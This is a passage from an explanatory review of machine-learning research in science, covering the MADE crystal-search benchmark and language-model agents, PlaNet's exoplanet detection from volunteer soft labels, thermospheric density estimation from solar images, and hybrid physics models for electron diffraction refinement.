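Most of the programs were fixed pipelines in which a planner chose a composition, a generator proposed structures for it and a selector picked one for the oracle. The main generator was Chemeleon, a neural network that produces realistic crystals. In one pipeline, the selector ranked 1,024 crystals from across the range of compositions using a surrogate model, which approximates the oracle with less compute. The surrogate (MACE) and the oracle (Orb-v3) are both neural networks that estimate energy from the positions of the atoms, but Orb-v3 is more accurate. The last program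 was an agent based on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025. The agent could use the generator and the surrogate as tools, in any order, and was given the results of its last 20 queries.

### What the searches found

The table gives averages over all 30 combinations.

| Program | Acceleration | Enhancement | Queries that made a find | Different compositions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 6.3 |
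| Random structures, language-model planner | 1.2 | 1.5 | 12% | 5.5 |
| Chemeleon alone | 1.7 | 1.7 | 19% | 10.4 |
| Chemeleon, language-model planner | 3.9 | 3.3 | 26% | 10.4 |
| Chemeleon, surrogate ranking | 6.4 | 5.3 | 39% | 19 |
| GPT-5.1 agent | 5.4 | 6.0 | 40% | 10.6 |

Surrogate ranking had the higher acceleration factor, while the agent had the higher enhancement factor. Each difference was about twice the standard error of the figures, which was 0.5 for acceleration and 0.4 for enhancement. Nearly every compound from the ranking pipeline had a different composition, whereas the agent found about two structures per composition and covered many more types of crystal symmetry.

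The two factors also make the programs look better than the raw counts do. 40% of the agent's queries led to a find, 3.3 times the baseline's rate, but its average enhancement factor is 6.0 because averaging the ratios gives extra weight to combinations where the baseline found almost nothing. In a few quinary systems where the baseline found nothing, the researchers set the acceleration factor to 50, the number of queries.

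Planning became more valuable as the number of elements grew. In the larger systems, a language-model planner with random structures outperformed Chemeleon with random compositions. A quinary system has many more possible compositions, so earlier results matter more in deciding where to look. Surrogate ranking got worse under stricter stability thresholds, while programs with planning kept more of their advantage. If the surrogate's estimate for a crystal on the hull is 0.05 eV per atom too high, the crystal still passes a threshold of 0.1 but fails one of 0.01.

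These results favour adaptive search over a single fixed ranking, but that is a fairly weak baseline. The ranking pipeline doesn't use the oracle's results to choose later candidates, and none of the programs in the main comparison corrects the surrogate as results come in. The surrogate may even have made the agent perform worse. When Malik and colleagues removed it, the agent's enhancement factors rose to 6.6 and 6.8, the highest in their tests on metals. They suggest that the surrogate's scores can mislead the agent. They also report that performance improves with the number of reasoning steps, but the enhancement factor barely changed, at 6.1, 6.0 and 6.0 with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps.

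The programs' relative performance also depends on the chemistry. Among oxides, 50% of surrogate ranking's queries led to a find, compared with 40% of the agent's. Among halides (compounds of elements such as chlorine), the agent did better, with 82% compared with 68% for surrogate ranking.

MADE's biggest limitation is that its oracle is a learned model. It counts a crystal as a discovery if Orb-v3 rates it as stable, without confirmation from a laboratory or a more exact quantum-mechanical calculation. The generator and the energy models also share training data from the Materials Project, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the search easier than a real one. They recommend training every part of a program only on the starting compounds, so that it can't reproduce others from its training data. Nobody can ensure this for GPT-5.1, whose training data may include crystals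 outside the starting set. MADE also accepts only one proposal at a time, so it doesn't test the choice of batches, which was the subject of BatchGFN.

A second evaluator that the search doesn't use would show how many finds depend on the scorer's errors. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research for Materials*, ran a similar check on a different task, in which an agent tried to improve models that predict materials' properties. The agent's preferred change was still the best on held-back data for nine of ten properties. But one type of change that had appeared to improve results by 1.4% on the structure-based tasks turned out to make predictions 3.0% worse.

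### Work since MADE

Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026), in *Online Surrogate Repair*, used MADE to test a program that does correct its surrogate. Each run has 300 proposals, and most of them receive only the surrogate's estimate. At 32 evenly spaced moments, the oracle evaluates one crystal from the archive of past proposals, and the surrogate takes the result into account from then on. The program chooses the crystal with the highest expected improvement,

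$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(y - y_{\text{best}},\, 0)\right],$$

which is the average amount by which its result $y$ would beat the best so far, counting a shortfall as zero.

To reach the same number of finds across 30 chemical systems, the program needed 86% fewer oracle queries with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 84% fewer with GPT-5.6-Luna, than an agent that consulted the oracle about every proposal. The count of finds is generous, however, because Feng and colleagues checked all the proposals with the oracle after the search without counting those queries. With DeepSeek, this credited the program with 54 finds from 32 queries, but a laboratory would have to test the other proposals to know which 54 they were. Under a stricter measure, which counts only crystals that the oracle evaluated during the search, the program still needed 78% to 82% fewer queries to match the best of them.

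Feng and colleagues also found that the data that most improve a surrogate's overall accuracy can be poor for finding the best design. In 40 artificial problems, they used 32 queries to improve a surrogate and measured how far the design it rated highest fell short of the true best. Choosing queries by expected improvement reduced this shortfall by 0.41 on a normalised scale. Querying where the surrogate was most uncertain reduced it by only 0.06, although this improved the surrogate's average accuracy more. BatchGFN's reward is also designed to reduce overall uncertainty, so a search like MADE's would probably need a different reward. BatchGFN allows this because it can use any score for a batch.

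Other groups have tested how well language models choose experiments. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) compares five open models with expected improvement from a Gaussian process on four materials tasks. The language models' choices were useful but variable, and their reliability depended on the task and on how the researchers presented the candidates. This is a reason to be cautious about MADE's planning results, most of which come from a single model.

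*SVGym (SciVerseGym)* (Cao, 2026) is an alternative environment for crystal search. A program starts from an existing crystal and edits it step by step, for example by replacing an element, moving an atom or stretching the cell. This avoids many of the invalid structures that can result from generating a whole crystal at once. The scores normally come from learned energy models, so a discovery is no more certain than one in MADE.

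Wen and Liu's *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) relies mainly on published laboratory measurements. They list MADE among existing environments for choosing experiments, most of which use simulated results. Their benchmark has six tasks in biology, chemistry and materials science. Five return recorded measurements, and the sixth uses a surrogate. The agent orders experiments in batches of 10 to 96. To pass, it must find enough good designs and produce a model that ranks unseen designs well. GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67%, but the ten agents together passed only 51 of 180. Of the 129 failed trials, 29 fell short only on finding designs, 34 only on the model, and 66 on both.

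One of those failures illustrates the batch problem. In one trial of a task about improving an enzyme, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good designs, more than the 190 required. But most were near-duplicates, and they covered only 142 distinct families, fewer than the 175 required. Testing agents on real measurements also has drawbacks. An agent can order only experiments that someone has already done, except in the task with a surrogate, and a language model may have seen the published results in training. Wen and Liu plan to connect the benchmark to a working laboratory, which would remove both problems.

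## Learning from imperfect labels and known physics

Active learning helps only if someone can collect the data the algorithm selects. In four other projects, Malik and his co-authors worked with existing data that were scarce, noisy or both. They used soft labels, which are training targets that give a degree of confidence instead of a plain yes or no, so that a model can learn from people who aren't sure. They also built known physics into models, which leaves less to learn from the data. Both methods can pass on errors, either from the people who made the labels or from the physical formula.

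### Products of furnace reactions

In a 2020 paper, Malik, Rhys Goodall and Alpha Lee built known chemistry into a model that predicts the main product of mixing and heating solids. Chemists still find this product largely by trial and error. The team used 16,231 recipes that software had extracted from published papers. In the full collection of extracted recipes, the chemical formulas were 93% accurate, but only 51% of the recipes were correct in every detail.

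The model starts with a list of numbers for each ingredient and adjusts each list several times to account for the other ingredients. It then predicts which elements the product contains, and then their proportions. It got the set of elements exactly right for 94.0% of test reactions, compared with 33.8% for the assumption that every element in the ingredients ends up in the product.

Much of this accuracy came from the model's built-in rule against new elements, called the "alchemy mask". For reactions with up to three ingredients, the mask raised the model's accuracy from 77.0% to 96.0% and that of a much simpler network from 62.5% to 93.3%, so the rule mattered more than the model's design for this part of the task. The design had a clearer effect on the uncertainty estimates. When the researchers discarded the predictions on which five copies of the model disagreed most, the average error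 in the proportions fell, but it hardly changed when they did the same with the simpler network.

Some of the model's apparent errors were faults in the data. In one case it confidently predicted about three sodium atoms for every four of cobalt, while the dataset listed three for each cobalt. The original experimenters had reported compounds with varying amounts of sodium, so the prediction was reasonable. The overall accuracy may be somewhat inflated because the researchers split the recipes at random, which can put near-identical reactions in both the training and the test data.

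### Planets that cross their star once

When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks a little of the light. Astronomers find most planets around other stars from these dips in brightness, called transits. NASA's Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS) watches one sector of the sky for about 27 days at a time and records the brightness of some 20,000 stars every two minutes.

Most search programs look for dips that repeat. They try many possible orbital periods, cut the brightness record into pieces of each length and lay the pieces on top of one another. At the right period, the dips line up and the noise averages out. Stacking $n$ dips makes the signal about $\sqrt{n}$ times stronger relative to the noise, so four dips make it about twice as strong. A planet with a year-long orbit crosses its star at most once in 27 days, which leaves nothing to stack. *Planet Hunters TESS II*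 (Eisner, Barragán and colleagues, 2020) explains that standard programs usually require at least two transits. *One Transit Is All You Need* (Priyanshu, 2026) says that the programs that check candidates afterwards often have the same limitation.

People can spot a single dip by eye. In the online project Planet Hunters TESS, 15 volunteers look at each star's record and mark anything that resembles a transit. Of the 90 most promising new candidates from the project's first two years, 73 showed only one transit.

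The project also mixes in records with simulated transits to measure each volunteer's skill. Finding a transit that most others missed adds more weight to a volunteer's markings, and missing one that most others found takes more away. The weighted markings give each record a score from 0 to 1, and experts inspect the 500 highest-scoring records in each sector.

Malik and his co-authors used these scores as soft labels for a neural network called PlaNet. If $y$ is the volunteers' score and $\hat{y}$ is the network's output, training minimises

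$$L = -\left[\,y \ln \hat{y} + (1-y)\ln(1-\hat{y})\,\right].$$

For a record with a score of 0.7, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network outputs 0.7. An output of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.39, but would give only 0.01 with a hard label of 1. Soft labels therefore discourage outputs that are more confident than the volunteers' scores. They also provide more examples to learn from, since about 21% of records have a score above zero but only about 1% contain a planet's transit.

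The first version of this work, *Discovering Long-period Exoplanets using Deep Learning with Citizen Science Labels* (Malik, Eisner and colleagues, 2022), tested PlaNet on eight sectors not used in training. It measured how well PlaNet ranked known planet candidates using precision, the share of flagged records that belong to a candidate, and recall, the share of candidates flagged. The area under the precision–recall curve combines the two over all thresholds, and a perfect ranking scores 1. PlaNet scored 0.227, a little below the volunteers' 0.261. When trained only on synthetic data, made by adding simulated dips to real records, it scored 0.091. The best training mixture was 80% volunteer scores, 10% synthetic transits and 10% synthetic eclipsing binaries, which are pairs of stars that pass in front of each other and often look like planets.

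For the 2025 article in *The Astronomical Journal*, Malik and colleagues added training sectors and tested on 11 later ones. They also used the experts' verdicts to correct volunteer scores that were confident but wrong.

| Ranking | Precision–recall area | Known candidates in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.412 | 52% |
| PlaNet, synthetic data only | 0.277 | 38% |
| PlaNet, volunteer scores only | 0.430 | 51% |
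| PlaNet, volunteer scores with expert corrections | 0.615 | 63% |

The abstract gives the improvement over volunteers as 20% in area under the precision–recall curve and 10% more candidates in the top 500 per sector. Both figures are roughly percentage points; in relative terms, the area grew by about half and the number of candidates by about a fifth. The volunteers' area was much higher than in the 2022 paper, and the two papers used different test sectors, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

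Almost all of the gain came from the expert corrections. Without them, PlaNet was about as good as the volunteers it learned from. The network can apply the experts' past judgments to new sectors, which is useful because experts have time for only a few hundred records in each.

Synthetic data no longer helped. Adding 10% lowered the area to 0.597, perhaps because the corrections already supplied the firm yes-or-no examples that synthetic data had provided in 2022. With 30%, PlaNet became much better at telling synthetic transits from synthetic binaries (an AUROC of 0.82 instead of 0.51), but its area on real candidates fell to 0.499.

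PlaNet is aimed at single transits, but the known candidates in its main test come from TESS's automated pipeline, which looks for repeating dips. Of the candidates that only the volunteers had found, PlaNet placed 33% in the top 500 and the volunteers placed 32%, but there were fewer than five such candidates per sector, too few to tell which did better.

Malik and colleagues also simulated live use by removing the pipeline's candidates and ranking what remained. PlaNet ranked 19 of 23 volunteer-found candidates in its top 500s, and the four it missed were mostly shallow single dips. The team then examined the 30 highest-ranked records in each sector that had not been in the volunteers' top 500 and found three more planet candidates, all of which other teams had already reported. The volunteers had spotted one of these, giving it a score of 0.94, but Malik and colleagues suspect that the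 project dismissed it because another team already had it.

The volunteers' and PlaNet's top 500s overlap by about 60%, which suggests that a combined score could find more planets than either alone. The authors propose this but did not test it. They also plan to add PlaNet to the project. It could rank a new sector within minutes, before any volunteer has looked at it, and remove records that clearly contain nothing. A second network, such as the one described in *NotPlaNET* (2024), could then remove false alarms from the shortlist. In 16 of 18 test sectors, that network rejected no planet candidates.

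In 2022 Malik and colleagues warned that the model could learn systematic errors from the volunteers' labels. Missing small planets could be one such error. Eisner and colleagues found that volunteers recovered 85% of candidates wider than four Earths but only 51% of those between three and four. PlaNet's trouble with shallow dips fits this pattern, although shallow dips are hard for any detector. Experts can correct false alarms, but they are unlikely to help much with missed planets because they see only the records that volunteers ranked highly.

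Priyanshu avoids transit labels at the detection stage by training a network to predict a star's normal brightness and flagging unexpected dips. The method recovered 32% of simulated single transits that dimmed the star by 0.1%. But when Priyanshu inspected the strongest new detections by eye, many came from flares, starspots or gaps in the data, so people still had to check the results.

### Density of the upper atmosphere

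Thin air slows satellites in low orbit. Solar activity heats this air and makes it denser at a given height. In February 2022 a minor geomagnetic storm increased the drag enough to destroy dozens of newly launched Starlink satellites, according to *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (2026). Uncertainty about the air's density also makes orbits harder to predict, which leads to unnecessary collision warnings.

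Standard models describe the Sun with a few daily indices, such as F10.7, the strength of its radio emission at a wavelength of 10.7 centimetres. *High-Cadence Thermospheric Density Estimation enabled by Machine Learning on Solar Imagery* (Malik, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) instead tests images from NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory, which were available every 12 minutes and show the extreme ultraviolet light that does most of the heating. The paper came out of the FDL-X programme, and Malik and James Walsh of Cambridge were joint first authors.

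One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers. A second network estimates the density from the average of these lists over four hours, the satellite's position and other inputs. The researchers trained and tested it on densities derived from the drag on several research satellites between 2010 and 2018.

They also tried residual learning, in which a network learns only the correction to a simpler model. The simpler model here was an exponential atmosphere, in which density falls by a fixed factor for each fixed gain in height. With measured density $\rho$ and the formula's value $\rho_{\text{exp}}$, the network's target is

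$$R = \ln \rho - \ln \rho_{\text{exp}} .$$

If the formula gives 4 units and the satellite measured 5, the target is $\ln 1.25$, or about 0.22. Logarithms keep the targets on a similar scale at all heights, although the density varies by orders of magnitude.

The table shows each model's mean percentage error and root-mean-square error. The latter depends heavily on the largest errors because it squares each error before averaging. JB08 is a standard model fitted to past observations, and Karman is an earlier neural model that uses the daily indices.

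| Model | Mean percentage error | Root-mean-square error (10⁻¹² kg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| JB08 | 21.6 | 7.22 |
| Karman | 15.6 | 3.60 |
| Karman with physical baseline | 14.2 | 4.32 |
| Images in place of indices | 16.7 | 3.63 |
| Images in place of indices, with baseline | 14.5 | 4.36 |
| Images and indices | 15.7 | 3.56 |
| Images and indices, with baseline | 14.0 | 4.23 |

The full model's percentage error is 1.6 points lower than Karman's. The physical baseline accounts for 1.4 of these points and the images for the other 0.2. Without the baseline, adding images to the indices didn't reduce the percentage error. The images are more useful as a replacement for the indices. The error was 23.5% with neither, and images alone removed most of the difference between that and the error with indices.

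The baseline also raised the root-mean-square error by about a fifth, both with and without images. The typical error shrank, but some of the largest errors grew. The authors don't explain why. Large absolute errors are most likely where the air is dense, where drag is also strongest, so an operator might prefer the version without the baseline.

The paper bases its claim to beat current operational models on comparisons with JB08 and a similar model, MSIS. It does not compare against HASDM, the model the US Space Force uses, which corrects JB08 with tracking data from calibration satellites.

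Frequent images should help most during solar flares, which can change the Sun's output within an hour. Malik and colleagues could not show this because, in an initial check, they could not distinguish the effects of flares from noise in the satellite measurements. Their model estimates density from solar data that has already been collected. *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* explains that forecasting drag also requires predicting the solar inputs.

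### Crystal structures from electron diffraction

In three-dimensional electron diffraction, researchers rotate a tiny crystal in an electron beam and record the pattern of spots at each angle. The method works on crystals too small for X-ray diffraction. Researchers then find the positions of the atoms through refinement, in which a program starts from a rough structure, simulates the spots, compares them with the measurements and adjusts the structure until the two match.

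Electrons interact so strongly with matter that many scatter more than once inside the crystal, which makes the brightness of the spots very sensitive to the crystal's thickness along the beam. As the crystal turns, this thickness changes in a way that depends on the crystal's shape. A flat plate 50 nanometres thick measures 100 nanometres along the beam when tilted by 60 degrees, while the thickness of a cylinder turning about its axis stays the same. Standard programs model crystals as simple shapes, but real crystals are irregular and may bend.

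In *Hybrid physics-machine learning models for quantitative electron diffraction refinements*, Malik, Doherty and colleagues (2026) kept the physics of scattering and used a neural network only for the unknown thickness. The network has about 4,400 parameters and predicts a thickness for each tilt angle. A differentiable simulation calculates the diffraction spots from this thickness and the current structure. The program then uses the simulation's derivatives to adjust the atoms' positions, their thermal vibrations and the network's parameters together, to reduce the mismatch between the calculated and measured spots. It repeats this process 200 times.

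The first tests used simulated data for quartz, paracetamol and caesium lead bromide. The researchers displaced the atoms by up to 0.2 ångströms in each direction (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the program returned them to within 0.0007 ångströms of their true positions on average. It also recovered the thickness at each angle. A version with one fixed thickness fitted the spots much worse, although it placed the atoms in quartz slightly more accurately. These tests were fairly easy, because the program used the same physics that had generated the data and the crystal's orientation was known exactly.

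The researchers then reanalysed published measurements of the same three substances and compared their results with those of the standard programs, DYNGO and JANA. The mismatch over strong spots is

$$R_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j - c_j|}{\sum_j a_j} ,$$

where $a_j$ and $c_j$ are the square roots of the measured and calculated brightness of spot $j$. A second measure, $wR_{\text{all}}$, covers all the spots and gives more weight to precise measurements. In each cell below, the standard result comes first and the hybrid result second.

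| Sample | $R_{\text{obs}}$ (%) | $wR_{\text{all}}$ (%) | Average thickness (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz | 5.7 / 4.2 | 6.6 / 4.3 | 44 / 85 |
| Caesium lead bromide | 5.5 / 6.4 | 6.8 / 6.7 | 69 / 44 |
| Paracetamol | 9.2 / 10.2 | 10.3 / 8.4 | 51 / 48 |

The hybrid method had the lower $wR_{\text{all}}$ for all three, but this is the measure it minimises. On strong spots it was better only for quartz, where the earlier analysis apparently used a single thickness, which left more room for improvement. The hybrid method also identified which of quartz's two mirror-image forms was in the sample, in agreement with earlier work. Its $wR_{\text{all}}$ was 4.3% for the correct form and 7.1% for the other.

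The thickness estimates are harder to trust. For quartz, the hybrid method's average is nearly twice the earlier value, a difference Malik and colleagues call "difficult to explain". Their simulation also fits best at 87 nanometres when they use a single thickness, so the network isn't the cause. Images of the crystal suggest the larger value is closer to the truth. For caesium lead bromide, thicknesses of 69 and 44 nanometres fit the data about equally well, so a good fit doesn't guarantee the right thickness. Malik and colleagues propose testing the method on samples cut to a known shape with an ion beam.

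The simulation leaves out beam damage and electrons that lose energy in the crystal. It also treats each atom as a neutral sphere, which ignores how chemical bonds shift electrons between atoms. A flexible thickness curve might compensate for some of the resulting errors and make the fit look better than the simulated physics justifies. Malik and colleagues suggest adding models of some of the missing effects, with physical constraints to prevent overfitting.

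Speed could make such additions practical. In a 2025 preprint of the same paper, joint first authors Malik and Tiarnan Doherty and their colleagues report that their optimiser refined simulated quartz about 50 times faster than a common method that also estimates how the derivatives change. The advantage was less clear for the other two substances. Both optimisers ran on the team's own simulation, so the result doesn't show how fast the team's method is compared with DYNGO and JANA.
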